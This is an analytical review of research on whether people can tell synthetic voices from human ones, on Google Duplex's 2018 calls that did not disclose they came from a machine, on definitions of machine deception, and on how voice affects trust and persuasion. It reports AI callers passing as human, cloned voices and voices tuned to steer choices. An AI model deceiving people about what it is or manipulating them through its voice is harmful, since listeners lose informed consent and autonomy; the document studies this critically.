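Listeners pay attention to hesitations such as "uh" and "um", but a machine can produce them too. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played the openings of scam calls to 22 Americans. Two men and two stock synthetic voices read the same four scripts, once calmly and once urgently, which made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The scripts included "uh", "um" and repeated words, so both the human and the synthetic clips contained hesitations.

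Listeners were right 37.5 per cent of the time. The paper reports this as reliably worse than guessing, but also gives a d′ of about zero, which would mean that they were guessing. These results would conflict if listeners had to choose between two answers, because someone who is right 37.5 per cent of the time about both kinds of voice has a d′ of about −0.6 and must be hearing a difference but labelling the voices the wrong way round.

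But the listeners could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers counted as wrong. If they had answered "uncertain" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest, they would have scored exactly 37.5 per cent. So 50 per cent is the wrong benchmark, and the claim that they did worse than chance is unsupported as stated.

The published votes on each clip suggest that this explains most of the shortfall. Of the 352 answers, 132 were right and at least 147 named the wrong source, which leaves at most 73 "uncertain" answers, or about a fifth. When listeners chose a source, they were right at most 47 per cent of the time. There were only two human speakers, so a slightly stiff performance by one could account for the rest of the shortfall. Although the results can show that people find the task hard, the study is too small to show that they are systematically wrong.

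Listeners said they took fillers, pauses, breaths and stumbles as signs of a person, and a smooth or monotone delivery as a sign of a machine. These rules may once have worked, but in this experiment they led people to mistake synthetic voices that said "um" for humans, and some flat human recordings for machines. One listener relied on what the caller was saying rather than how the voice sounded, and thought it had to be AI because banks use automated systems.

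Listeners' confidence also didn't indicate when they were wrong. "Very confident" was the most common rating for three of the six synthetic clips that listeners most often took for human. The nine of the 22 listeners who said they had taken part in cybersecurity training got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong, compared with 10 for the whole group.

### Training the ear

People could perhaps learn better rules for recognizing synthetic voices. According to Sun and colleagues, one short course taught students to listen for pitch, pauses, audible breaths and the small bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t". Afterwards, the students were unsure less often and did better on clips they had previously been unsure about. In the 2023 experiment with English and Mandarin, hearing examples of synthetic speech beforehand helped listeners only slightly.

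Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested whether the brain can learn to distinguish synthetic speech from human speech before the listener can use that learning to tell them apart. Thirty native Mandarin speakers judged whether 297 spoken sentences were human or synthetic while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. People had spoken a third of the sentences, and the rest came from two versions of a voice-cloning program, one with extra training on the speakers' voices. The participants then listened for about twelve minutes to stories labelled "human" or "AI", and judged another 297 recordings of new sentences.

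Average d′ for telling human speech from both kinds of clone rose from 0.38 to 0.54, which would raise the accuracy of a listener with no bias towards either answer from about 58 to 61 per cent. The increase only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The paper's full title says that training "does not improve" discrimination, which is a little too strong. A small improvement is quite possible, because average d′ also rose for each kind of clone taken separately and thirty people are too few to rule it out.

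The participants' threshold for answering "AI" changed much more. After training, they gave that answer more readily for both human and synthetic voices. Two thirds of the labelled stories were synthetic, so they may simply have learned to expect more synthetic voices. Counting only the clones they correctly identified would have made the training seem to have worked.

The researchers modelled how electrical activity in the brain follows the rise and fall of speech volume. Before training, the brain's responses to human speech and to the clones did not differ significantly. Afterwards, they differed at delays of about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. Two other analyses of the brain recordings found little.

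This suggests that the auditory system can register a difference that listeners can't yet use to identify the voice correctly. Human speech did vary more in volume than synthetic speech, at rates of roughly 5 to 12 times a second. But the labelled stories may not have caused the change in the brain. All the participants heard them, so listening to hundreds of sentences could have had the same effect, and the sentences after training were different from those before. In any case, a brain response that doesn't help listeners tell the voices apart is at most a reason to think that longer or better training might work.

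### Overhearing a conversation

A machine that holds a conversation has more to get right than one that reads out a sentence, because it has to reply suitably, and in a suitable tone, to remarks it can't predict. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran what they describe as the first Turing test of speech-to-speech systems. In a Turing test, people judge whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.

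Twenty-eight volunteers recorded conversations with nine systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To stop the systems from behaving like assistants, the volunteers often told them to play a part, such as a friend just back from a holiday in Europe, and not to mention that they were AI. The researchers added conversations between two people, and others in which speech synthesisers voiced both sides of a script. Most recordings lasted 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 people listened to them and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human.

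The players called real people human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. They called the systems human in 7 to 31 per cent of trials, depending on the system and the language. Kimi-K1.5, a Chinese model, had the highest English score, at 31 per cent, but scored only 11 per cent in Chinese. GPT-4o was more consistent, at 26 per cent in English and 23 per cent in Chinese.

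The players were far from guessing. Comparing only the human conversations with those of the nine systems gives a d′ of about 1.5, higher than every figure from the clip studies above except one implausible one. Their overall accuracy of 73 per cent looks poor because about two thirds of the recordings contained synthetic speech, so a player who always answered "machine" would have scored about 67 per cent.

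To find out which features made the systems sound like machines, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate the recordings on 18 features, from "strongly machine-like" to "strongly human-like". The systems came close to people in remembering what the other speaker had said, following a line of thought and pronunciation. Their delivery was much worse, with too regular a rhythm, stress on the wrong words or on none, and few fillers or breaths. Their persona was also unconvincing, because they agreed, thanked and apologised too much and talked as if they were reading from a document. When someone mentions a plan to spend five days travelling around Korea, such a system may answer "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

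These ratings are not fully independent. Three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed the ratings and changed 29 per cent of them, by about two points on a five-point scale. An expert who knows that a speaker is a machine may well hear its rhythm as mechanical.

Text conversations offer better support for the same explanation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat by text with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the human. When the models had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, people picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B, an open model, 56 per cent of the time. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, both did much worse without the persona. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for speech, because participants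 chose between two partners instead of judging one. Still, if a model's written words can pass for a person's, its failure to pass in speech probably has a lot to do with how it delivers them.

Experience with AI seemed to help. The players most familiar with it were right 79 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the least familiar. Li and colleagues suggest that the public may get better at recognising machines as it gets used to them. That depends on whether people learn something lasting or only the quirks of a particular generation of systems. Learning to notice gushing replies, for example, will not help once developers have fixed them. Sun and colleagues describe a large study of clips from 2022, in which experience with information technology gave no advantage.

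The systems' pass rates were low even though several choices in the experiment favored them. The researchers left out many human conversations with interruptions, because many of the systems couldn't interrupt. They evened out the pauses between turns, so listeners couldn't identify a system by its slow replies. They also discarded recordings in which a system said it was a machine.

Other features could have helped or hindered the players. They could only listen, so they could not ask a speaker an awkward question, but they may have noticed things that a person busy talking would miss. The volunteers knew they were talking to machines and may have spoken more carefully, as people do to Alexa. The players could therefore sometimes have recognised a machine from the way the human was talking to it.

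### Newer systems

The players made their judgements up to 15 September 2025, a long time ago for this technology. The nine systems came out in 2024 and 2025. Full-duplex models released since then murmur and laugh, and have made progress on some of the weaknesses Li and colleagues identified. A test that leaves out interruptions would now hide one of these models' strengths.

The most informative newer result comes from video calls. In October 2026 the San Francisco company Tavus presented Griffin-Lite, a full-duplex model that generates a person's voice and moving image together. *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the company's test. Fifty-four people each had a one-minute call without knowing who or what was at the other end, and 26 of them (48 per cent) took the model for a real person. Only 2.4 per cent had done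 so with the company's previous system. Tavus' *Griffin* page also gives 48 per cent as its headline result.

With 54 people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 35 to 61 per cent. The report also doesn't give the rate at which people judged real callers to be human in the same test, which was as low as 70 per cent for the Chinese recordings in Li and colleagues' experiment. Without that rate, d′ cannot be calculated. One minute is also a short test, and a machine has more chances to make a mistake in ten minutes.

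Even so, these people were talking live with the machine and could see its face as well as hear its voice. Flaws in the face could have given the machine away, so the voice alone might have fooled even more people, although a convincing face could also have made up for a weaker voice. Tavus has given Griffin-Lite only to a small group of trusted testers, saying people could too easily mistake it for a human.

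Nobody seems to have published a similar test of GPT‑Live, PersonaPlex or Block's Dessa. Researchers who study full-duplex speech mostly measure other things. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026), for example, evaluates how such models take turns, which affects how human they sound but doesn't show whether listeners are fooled. Pass rates of 7 to 31 per cent are very likely too low for the best systems at the end of 2026. How close those systems come to people when callers can only hear them is still an open question, which a fairly inexpensive study could answer.

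### Listeners who don't expect a machine

Unlike most people answering the phone, everyone who sorted voices in these experiments had a reason to wonder whether each one was real. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which knowing beforehand that they might hear synthetic speech affected whether people recognised it.

In a second experiment, Barrington and colleagues didn't tell the 304 participants that any of the voices might be artificial, which made it closer to an ordinary call. The participants heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the typical participant answered "same" every time. The typical participant also answered "same" 83 per cent of the time when one clip was a clone, and 11 per cent of the time when the clips were of two different people with similar voices.

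Clones therefore usually passed as the person they copied, but not always. When a clone sounded slightly off, participants could report it only by answering that the voice was somebody else's. Nobody asked whether they suspected a machine, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them did. It does show how an audible difference can lead to the wrong conclusion when a person isn't thinking about machines, as when the man on the phone blames an odd rhythm on a bad line.

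Someone answering the phone would be right to need more evidence than listeners in experiments do before suspecting that a voice is synthetic. In most experiments, at least half of the voices are synthetic. Suppose that only one in fifty of a person's calls comes from a machine, and that this person can tell the voices apart as well as Barrington and colleagues' listeners and is as quick to suspect a machine. Out of 1,000 calls, the person would correctly suspect about 12 of the 20 machines, but would also suspect about 320 of the 980 humans. Nearly all of these suspicions would be wrong, and the person would soon learn to ignore them.

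A sensible person in his position would raise his threshold for suspecting a machine. If he were willing to wrongly suspect only one human caller in a hundred, he would catch about one machine in eighteen with a d′ of 0.7. With a d′ of 1.5, roughly what the players in the Turing test achieved, he would still catch only one in five. That second figure assumes he can hear the difference as well as the players could, but has less reason to suspect a machine.

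The figure of one call in fifty is invented, and real calls differ from experiments in other ways. Someone answering a call about his appointment has to think about the appointment, which leaves him less attention for the voice. He can't replay the call, whereas Bhatti and colleagues' listeners could replay each clip once. But he can ask questions, and a longer call gives the machine more chances to say something no receptionist would say. None of the experiments above measured the combined effect of these differences. That would take unannounced calls from both machines and people, followed by a question about who had called that didn't suggest a machine.

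As synthetic callers become common, people may again lower their threshold for suspecting a machine, but they would then mistake more humans for machines. With a d′ of 0.7, a listener who correctly identifies half of the machines will also mistake nearly a quarter of the humans for machines.

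## When a human-sounding machine deceives

Someone answering the phone is unlikely to recognize a good synthetic voice by ear, so whoever deploys the machine largely decides whether that person learns they are talking to one. In May 2018 Google demonstrated an automated caller that did not identify itself as a machine. The dispute that followed raises the question of when a human-sounding machine deceives people.

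### Google Duplex

On 8 May 2018, at Google's developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of an experimental system called Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. Quartz quoted it telling the salon, "Umm, I'm looking for something around May 3rd", and noted that it filled silences with "Mm-hmm". The receptionist took the booking and, according to Natale's *Deceitful Media* (2021), believed she was speaking with a real person. The Inquirer's *Human-sounding Google Assistant sparks ethics questions* (2018) says only that staff "evidently" didn't realise they were talking to a machine, an inference from how they spoke. Natale also records doubts about whether the recordings were genuine, since the businesses never identified themselves, there was no background noise, and nobody asked the caller for a phone number.

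Google's engineers had added the hesitations on purpose. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) explains that Duplex said "hmm" or "uh" where it had to join very different pieces of sound, or to signal that it was still processing. In user studies, conversations with these hesitations sounded more familiar and natural. When the other person expected an instant answer, Duplex could switch to faster, less reliable methods, and it then usually sounded more hesitant. So some of the "um"s accurately signaled that the system needed a moment or wasn't sure. It's harder to say the same of the pauses before replies to complicated sentences, which the engineers sometimes lengthened because this made the conversation feel more natural.

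The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying". She objected that the caller didn't disclose that it was a bot and that it used "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person who answered (Fortune, 2018). Speech Technology's *Google’s Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice* reports that critics called such features "deception by design".

Google's announcement had promised transparency, but it specifically promised to make clear only "the intent of the call". A business would learn that someone wanted a table, but not necessarily that software was asking for it. According to Bloomberg News' *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018), the company hadn't yet agreed on how to build the product. Two days after the demonstration, Google said it was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in".

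Google then tested the system with real businesses, in a trial that Scientific American describes as small and slow. By then Duplex was to identify itself as an automated service, according to Popular Science's *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service*, but it could still say "um". "We're not trying to impersonate people with this," said Google's Scott Huffman, who added that the hesitations made the conversation more natural and so more likely to succeed. Google had met Tufekci's first objection but not her second. Whether the second still holds once a caller has identified itself as a machine depends on what counts as deception.

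### False beliefs and intentions

Natale cites a broad traditional definition, under which deceiving people means causing them to believe something false. By this definition, Duplex deceived the receptionist if she thought a person was calling, whether or not Google intended it. Public Citizen (2023), an American consumer group, similarly argues that systems it calls "counterfeit people" can deceive without having goals of their own, as long as they can systematically induce false beliefs.

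In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) define deception as a deliberate act to change someone's beliefs towards something known to be untrue. But they depart from this definition elsewhere, counting some human-like design as deception even if the designer didn't intend it. Lying is usually defined more narrowly. The dictionary definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, which the entry goes on to criticise, requires a false statement as well as an intention to deceive. A machine's "um" isn't a statement, so it can't be a lie by that definition, though it can mislead.

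A definition of deception that leaves out intention is too broad. Natale mentions a walker who mistakes a bush for a deer. The bush causes a false belief, but hardly anyone would say it deceived the walker. Requiring intention makes the definition too narrow, especially for recent voice models. Google's engineers chose to add "um"s to Duplex, but Moshi learned its hesitations from recorded telephone calls, and nobody decided when it should hesitate. Any intention to deceive would have to lie in earlier decisions, either to train on those recordings or to release a model whose effect on listeners was easy to foresee.

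In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher proposes a definition of robot deception that doesn't depend on what the machine intends. Under his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves some ulterior end. The end may be the robot's own or that of a third party, such as its manufacturer. Danaher compares the second case to Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with a man whose letters someone else is writing. A trick that fools nobody still counts as deception, because the definition doesn't require anyone to end up with a false belief.

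Much of this disagreement goes away if one separates deception from blame. Whether Duplex deceived the receptionist depends on what she came to believe, while Google's blame depends on what its staff intended or could have foreseen.

### What the speaker is and what it feels, wants or can do

The receptionist was wrong about what was calling her. A woman who bought her own smart speaker is unlikely to make that mistake, but she may wrongly believe that it enjoys her company, or that it has stopped recording. Danaher sorts robotic deception by what the misleading signal is about:

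- *External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot might mislead a patient about her health to sell her treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with machines, objects on these grounds to robots that laugh, cry or express concern.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals a capacity or state that the robot has.

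Danaher's example of concealment comes from Margot Kaminski and colleagues. A robot turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps filming. People who look away can no longer see much, so the gesture makes others less guarded.

Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger, in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), build on this example with a taxonomy of "dishonest anthropomorphism", human-like features that give a false impression of what a machine is or does. *Block that metaphor* (2018), a column that describes an early draft of the paper, says they wanted engineers to be able to design for the opposite, honest anthropomorphism. It also presents a household robot as an extension of its manufacturer into the owner's private space.

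A voice can do something similar. Suppose a smart speaker says "good night" and falls silent, but its microphone stays on and sends audio to the company. A person who says "good night" is usually leaving or going to sleep, but a full-duplex model may be doing neither.

Danaher complains that "dishonest anthropomorphism" covers both faking a capacity and hiding one, although a robot can do either without the other. He considers hiding one much more serious. But the two categories overlap when the deception is about what is speaking. A machine that calls someone without disclosing what it is uses the same voice to suggest that it is human and to hide that it is a machine. The overlap matters because Danaher is lenient about superficial signals, but his leniency concerns feelings and capacities and gives no reason to excuse a machine for passing as a human being.

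He also argues that concealment can amount to betrayal if the robot is a companion, since friends owe each other a loyalty that buyers and sellers don't. He thinks this harm makes sense only if the friendship was real. That doesn't seem right. If a man pretends to love a woman and takes her savings, she has good reason to feel betrayed, partly because he was pretending.

### Illusions that users accept

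Natale widens the word "deception" to cover much of what happens when people knowingly use a talking machine. By "banal deception" he means everyday features of media that exploit how people perceive and think, such as their tendency to hear a personality in a voice. It has five characteristics: it is ordinary, it has some value for users, they take it for granted without thinking of it as deception, it leaves gaps for their imagination to fill, and designers work to produce it. A voice without a face leaves large gaps, so users can each imagine their own Alexa. Natale thinks this helps explain why voice assistants have become much more influential than humanoid robots.

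These users wish an assistant good night even though they know it doesn't sleep as people do. Natale considers the objection that he makes deception indistinguishable from normal perception. He replies that deception is a spectrum with fraud at one end, and that studying the mild cases helps to explain the blatant ones. He argues that whether a case is acceptable depends on its outcome. For example, a companion robot's cuteness may be harmless until the company uses the owner's affection for the robot to influence her politics.

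That approach may be reasonable for a historian of media, but it doesn't work well for Duplex. The salon call ended in an ordinary appointment. If the call wronged the receptionist, it was by leaving her with a false belief she had no chance to accept or refuse, and the outcome alone doesn't show that.

Others defend the illusion by comparing it to theatre, arguing that a natural voice is a convention, like an actor's, and deceives nobody who knows about it. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, uses stage magic to analyse speaking machines. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, describe a game of make-believe in which people imagine that the machine has a life of its own, including things it does while they aren't looking. This is close to the depiction account. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026),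 in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, report Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay's suggestion that such deception can be acceptable if it is consensual and the deceiver has no malign intent.

The theatre defence works only for people who know they are hearing a performance, and the receptionist didn't know. It also covers only what the audience has agreed to. Someone who enjoys Alexa as a character hasn't thereby agreed to be secretly recorded.

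Natale and the defenders of make-believe often describe the same user, so their dispute is partly about whether to call her experience deception. They also disagree about what she notices. A theatregoer knows that someone chose the lighting to affect her, but Natale thinks users seldom consider that someone chose the voice for the same reason. Researchers could test this by asking users why they think the company picked such a warm voice.

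### Four cases

The table applies three of these tests to four cases. The answers in the last column follow from Danaher's account, though he doesn't discuss these cases.

| | Does it cause a false belief? | Do its makers intend one? | Is it deception for Danaher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking caller that never discloses | Usually, about what is calling | Probably, or they foresee it | Yes |
| Known assistant that says it is delighted to hear from the user | Only if the user believes in the delight | Perhaps not | Usually not |
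| Caller that discloses once, then sighs and laughs | Not about what it is, if the listener heard | Hard to say | Usually not |
| Cloned voice of someone who has lost their speech | At most about how the sound is made | No | No |

A machine that makes calls without disclosing what it is deceives people on almost any definition, even if it never says anything false, but the deception doesn't necessarily do much harm. Danaher discusses Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who accept robotic deception if it serves a greater good. A defender of Duplex could point to users who can't hear or don't speak the local language, both of whom Leviathan and Matias list among those who might benefit. That benefit is a reason to make the calls, but it only weakly supports concealment, because the software could book these users' tables just as well after disclosing that it was a machine, unless businesses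 refused to deal with it.

When a voice assistant says it is delighted, the statement would probably be untrue of any machine. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (2022) classifies such remarks as implicit deception, and reserves "explicit" for a machine that fails to confirm it is non-human when someone asks. But hotel receptionists say they are delighted to see every guest, and nobody thinks they are reporting their feelings. If the assistant's words are also only a polite formula, they violate no expectation.

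A machine's "delighted" is harder to excuse as a polite formula when it is spoken. When a tired receptionist says the word, guests hear it as a formula. A voice model can say it with a quick breath and a rising pitch, which in a person would be some evidence of sincerity. The remark can therefore mislead listeners even if it would be innocent as text.

Babel and colleagues would judge the remark severely. They rank systems on four levels by what the machine claims to have: no human qualities (level 0), only human-likeness, while insisting that it is a machine (1), agency as well (2), or a self with feelings (3). They would allow level 3 only in rare cases such as preventing a suicide, where a machine might say "I will miss you if you die". An assistant that claims to feel delight seems to belong on the same level. Applying that restriction to a greeting is too strict, and it shows why the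 words alone are a poor guide to how much a system misleads people.

Suppose a caller, roughly like the later version of Duplex but more expressive, tells a man at the start of a call that it is an automated system, then sighs when he can't find his diary. If the sigh still makes him hurry, he is acting as if he were making it impatient, though he would deny that if asked. He may have no false belief, in which case "deception" is the wrong word. "Manipulation" would be better if the designers wanted him to hurry. If he missed the disclosure, he is in the same position as the salon's receptionist.

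The cloned voice is the most useful test because the sound is entirely artificial. A woman who has lost her speech to illness types her words, and software reads them out in a copy of her old voice. The person she calls can't tell that the speech is synthetic and may believe she is physically speaking. But people normally infer from a caller's voice who is addressing them and that she means what they hear. Both inferences are correct here, so a listener can fail to recognise synthetic speech without being deceived about who is speaking.

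Software that speaks in a user's own voice raises a different problem if it also begins to write her sentences. If she picks one of three suggested replies, the words are still arguably hers. If she switches the system on and leaves the room, her friend is talking to a machine that sounds like her. This deception is worse than Google Duplex's because the friend thinks he knows exactly who is speaking.

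### From a human-like voice to deception

The general case that human-like voices deceive people has four premises:

1. A human-like voice suggests that a person is speaking, or at least something that feels and understands.
2. When a machine is speaking, the suggestion is false.
3. Listeners come to believe it.
4. The people who make or use the machine intend this, or foresee it and let it happen.

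If all four hold, those people are deceiving listeners by means of the machine.

A phone call suggests that a person is speaking. This may be because of the setting and not the voice, since people hear recorded voices in lifts and from satellite navigation without supposing that anyone is there. But in Schroeder and Epley's experiments, people were more likely to think that a human had created a script if they heard it than if they read it, so the voice may matter too. If machine callers become common enough, a natural voice on the phone may stop suggesting a person.

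Although nobody disputes that a machine isn't a person in the sense the receptionist assumed, Danaher disputes that its signs of feeling are false. He argues that outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings, since even his partner can't look inside his head to check that he loves her. So if a robot's behaviour is consistent and complete enough, he thinks people are entitled to take its affection as real. He concludes that neither having the wrong biology nor lacking a brain should outweigh such behaviour.

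How a machine came to behave as it does is also evidence, and it can weaken the other evidence. A dog's whimper is a good sign of pain partly because nobody trained the dog to reproduce recordings of whimpering. Moshi learned from recordings in which people laugh, which is enough to explain why it laughs, whether or not it feels amused. This doesn't prove that such a system feels nothing. Babel and colleagues call artificial selfhood "an explicit lie", which is hard to reconcile with their stated agnosticism about AI sentience. A weaker, safer premise is that the voice suggests feelings but its sound gives little reason to believe in them.

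A designer interviewed for *Listening to the Voices* (2024) thought people could easily distinguish a human from a device that "just speaks like a human". A user in the same study thought that voice assistants in particular let people believe the assistants are human, and another mentioned elderly relatives who are polite to the machine. But Pradhan and colleagues' older participants showed that politeness is poor evidence of such a belief. The designer is probably right that people know a machine they bought themselves isn't human.

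But people who know that something is a machine can still be wrong about what it can do. An adult who knows GPT‑Live is software might take its "mhmm" as a sign that it is following, and Peng and colleagues' tests of similar models suggest that this could be wrong. Telling that person that the speaker is a machine wouldn't correct the mistake. The tests covered only the models, so it is unknown how many users make it. Beatrice Marchegiani, whose work Ferrario and colleagues also review, thinks the central problem is that false beliefs of this kind undermine people's autonomy, whether or not anyone intended them.

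*The makers' intention.* Huffman said Google wanted calls to go smoothly and wasn't trying to impersonate anyone, and he may well have been sincere. An essay in Philosophy News proposes that AI systems have only the human-like qualities they need for their core functions, and an "um" that covers a processing delay might pass that test. But the original calls went smoothly partly because the voice sounded human, and nothing in them told people they were talking to a machine. A single sentence would have done so, as Google accepted within two days. A company that omits that sentence today knows how its calls are likely to mislead people.

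## Trust, persuasion and attachment in spoken conversation

People who know they are talking to a machine can still take its bad advice, buy what it recommends or come to depend on its company. According to the erosion argument, some of this happens because voice makes people less aware that they are talking to a machine, but most of the evidence is only about whether voice changes what people do.

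### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Anuschka Schmitt, an information systems researcher at the London School of Economics, argues in LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025) that the more lifelike a voice sounds, the more people overestimate the system behind it. She worries that they will then rely on it too much in settings such as surgery or financial advice. Her team reached this view by reviewing earlier research and real-world uses, which can identify a risk but doesn't show how often people follow bad advice because of a voice.

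Rated trust is what people say about a system on a questionnaire. Reliance is whether they follow its advice, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong. These measures don't always agree. Suppose a woman gets answers to 100 questions about medicines, of which 80 are correct. When she reads the answers, she accepts 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. When she hears them, she accepts 68 of the correct ones and 13 of the wrong ones. Voice has increased her overreliance, but it has also led her to accept eight more correct answers. Her d′, which measures how well she tells right answers from wrong ones, is about 0.7 both times, so voice has only lowered her threshold for believing an answer. A worse effect would be to make wrong answers harder to recognize. An experiment can distinguish these two effects only if it includes both right and wrong advice and keeps track of which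 is which.

### Hearing a mistake and reading it

Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, compared written and spoken answers. In two online experiments, 399 and 398 people in Germany received six answers from an invented service called Yoursearch. Half read the answers as search-engine results, and the other half heard the same words in the voice of a smart speaker. Three of the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

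| | Correct, read | Wrong, read | Correct, heard | Wrong, heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 5.73 | 5.16 | 5.85 | 5.49 |
| Second experiment | 5.84 | 5.24 | 5.94 | 5.56 |

The figures for the first experiment come from its statistical model. The paper's text gives 5.79 for correct answers in both groups. That doesn't fit the groups' overall averages and is probably the two groups' figures combined.

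In both experiments, readers rated false answers about 0.6 of a point less credible than true ones, while listeners rated them about 0.4 of a point less credible. Voice therefore made answers sound more credible overall and also slightly narrowed the gap between true and false ones, which is the more worrying of the two effects. The difference between listeners and readers is small, though. A randomly chosen listener would rate a false answer higher than a randomly chosen reader would about 57 per cent of the time, and the readers were hardly sceptical themselves, giving false answers more than 5 out of 7.

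Listeners in both experiments also rated answers without a source as highly as answers from a reputable source. Readers rated them lower in the first experiment but not in the second. According to *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a notice about Gaiser's doctoral thesis from IWM, the institute where she wrote it, users of smart speakers rarely question the answers they get.

These results are ratings, and nobody had to act on the advice. The label also changed with the medium, so some of the difference may come from what people expect of smart speakers and search engines. A chatbot's written answers got a similar boost in the encyclopedia comparison described earlier, so the boost may not require a voice.

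In the short article *Hearing or Reading*, Utz describes an answer that listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80 per cent of patients don't have the typical symptoms. She offers two explanations for why listeners miss mistakes like this. One is that a human-like voice makes people feel they are dealing with an intelligent being, so they assume it is telling the truth, as they would in a conversation. The other is that speech is harder to process. Listeners who stumble over the 80 per cent figure have to remember the previous sentence because they can't go back to it as readers can.

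Only the first explanation concerns awareness of the machine, since the second would apply equally to a human doctor on the radio. A simple experiment could distinguish between them by showing readers the text one phrase at a time, at the pace of speech, with no way to go back. If these readers missed as many mistakes as the listeners, the human-like voice would not be the cause.

### Advice on a diagnosis

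In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) studied decisions as well as ratings. Their 81 participants, most of them under 35, each read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms and picked one of three diagnoses for each. An AI symptom checker then recommended a diagnosis aloud, with a brief reason, and they picked again. By design, it agreed with each participant four times and disagreed four times. It used a human-like voice with audible breaths and the occasional "ähm" for half of the cases, and a flat, low and slightly slow voice for the other half.

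Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 1.2 per cent of the time when it agreed. The type of voice made no significant difference to how often they changed their minds, how confident they were or how long they took to decide. They did rate the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy than the other one, so asking only about trust would have shown an effect of voice that did not appear in their decisions.

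The result doesn't rule out an effect on decisions. The AI disagreed 162 times in each voice, and by a rough calculation the experiment could have missed a difference of about ten percentage points. Each participant heard both voices in one session and may have thought of them as a single system with two settings. Participants also rated both voices as fairly artificial, so the experiment provides little evidence about a voice that could pass for a person's.

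Röthlingshöfer and colleagues treat the 45.7 per cent as a sign that people rely too much on AI, but their experiment can't show that because they didn't score any of the diagnoses as correct. The participants were only moderately sure of their first choices, at about 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and they had just heard a reason to prefer another answer. People without medical training could sensibly change their minds about half the time in that situation.

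The confidence ratings are more troubling. Participants' confidence rose by nearly a full point on the seven-point scale when the AI agreed with them, but fell by only about a third of a point when it disagreed and they stuck to their choice. If a person and the AI are both wrong, its agreement could reassure her about a symptom that needs a doctor. But confidence changed to the same degree with both voices, and participants knew all along that the advice came from an AI.

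### Sounding human and sounding sure

Some qualities of a voice seem to change people's choices. In a 2024 experiment by Mateusz Dubiel and colleagues, cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, the quality of a synthetic voice influenced what people chose, even when the options stayed the same. Dubiel and colleagues suggested that this could be a "dark pattern", a design that steers people towards what serves the designer rather than the user.

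*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects from a test of female synthetic voices in Mandarin on 36 people. The voices were authoritative, overly friendly, emotional, urgent or hesitant. When people were getting answers to questions, an authoritative voice raised the share who chose the answer the researchers were pushing from 22.7 to 77.3 per cent. In a shopping task, the share who chose the product rose from 2.9 to 61.7 per cent. The paper presents the second result as an increase of 2,027.6 per cent, but that figure depends heavily on a baseline close to zero, which a few different choices among 36 participants would have changed enormously. Even so, a rise of more than fifty percentage points is hard to attribute to chance.

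The two experiments varied different things, which may explain why delivery mattered so much in one and not at all in the other. Zhang and colleagues made a voice more authoritative. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues made one more human, and their participants found it no more competent than the machine-like voice. Hesitations also affect how sure a speaker sounds, so the "ähm"s could have made the human-like voice both more likeable and less convincing. On this reading, people's decisions depend on how certain a voice sounds, and a machine-like voice can sound certain too.

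Among people, a confident tone is an imperfect but useful clue to knowledge, because speakers tend to hesitate when they are unsure. A synthetic voice sounds as confident as its developers have made it. A listener who doesn't allow for this misjudges the machine, but she can do so while fully aware that it is a machine. Zhang and colleagues report that their manipulations often worked without people consciously detecting them. These people didn't notice that someone had adjusted the voice to influence them. That kind of unawareness is perhaps more dangerous, but the erosion argument is about people losing awareness that they are talking to a machine.

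### Persuasion

In the camera experiment described earlier, Voorveld and colleagues attributed the best voice's advantage over text to the agent seeming more human and more personal. Neither impression implies that people forgot they were talking to a machine. That voice stressed what was new to the particular listener, so it was fairly accurate to find it personal. The experiment measured attitudes towards a brand, which may not lead to a purchase.

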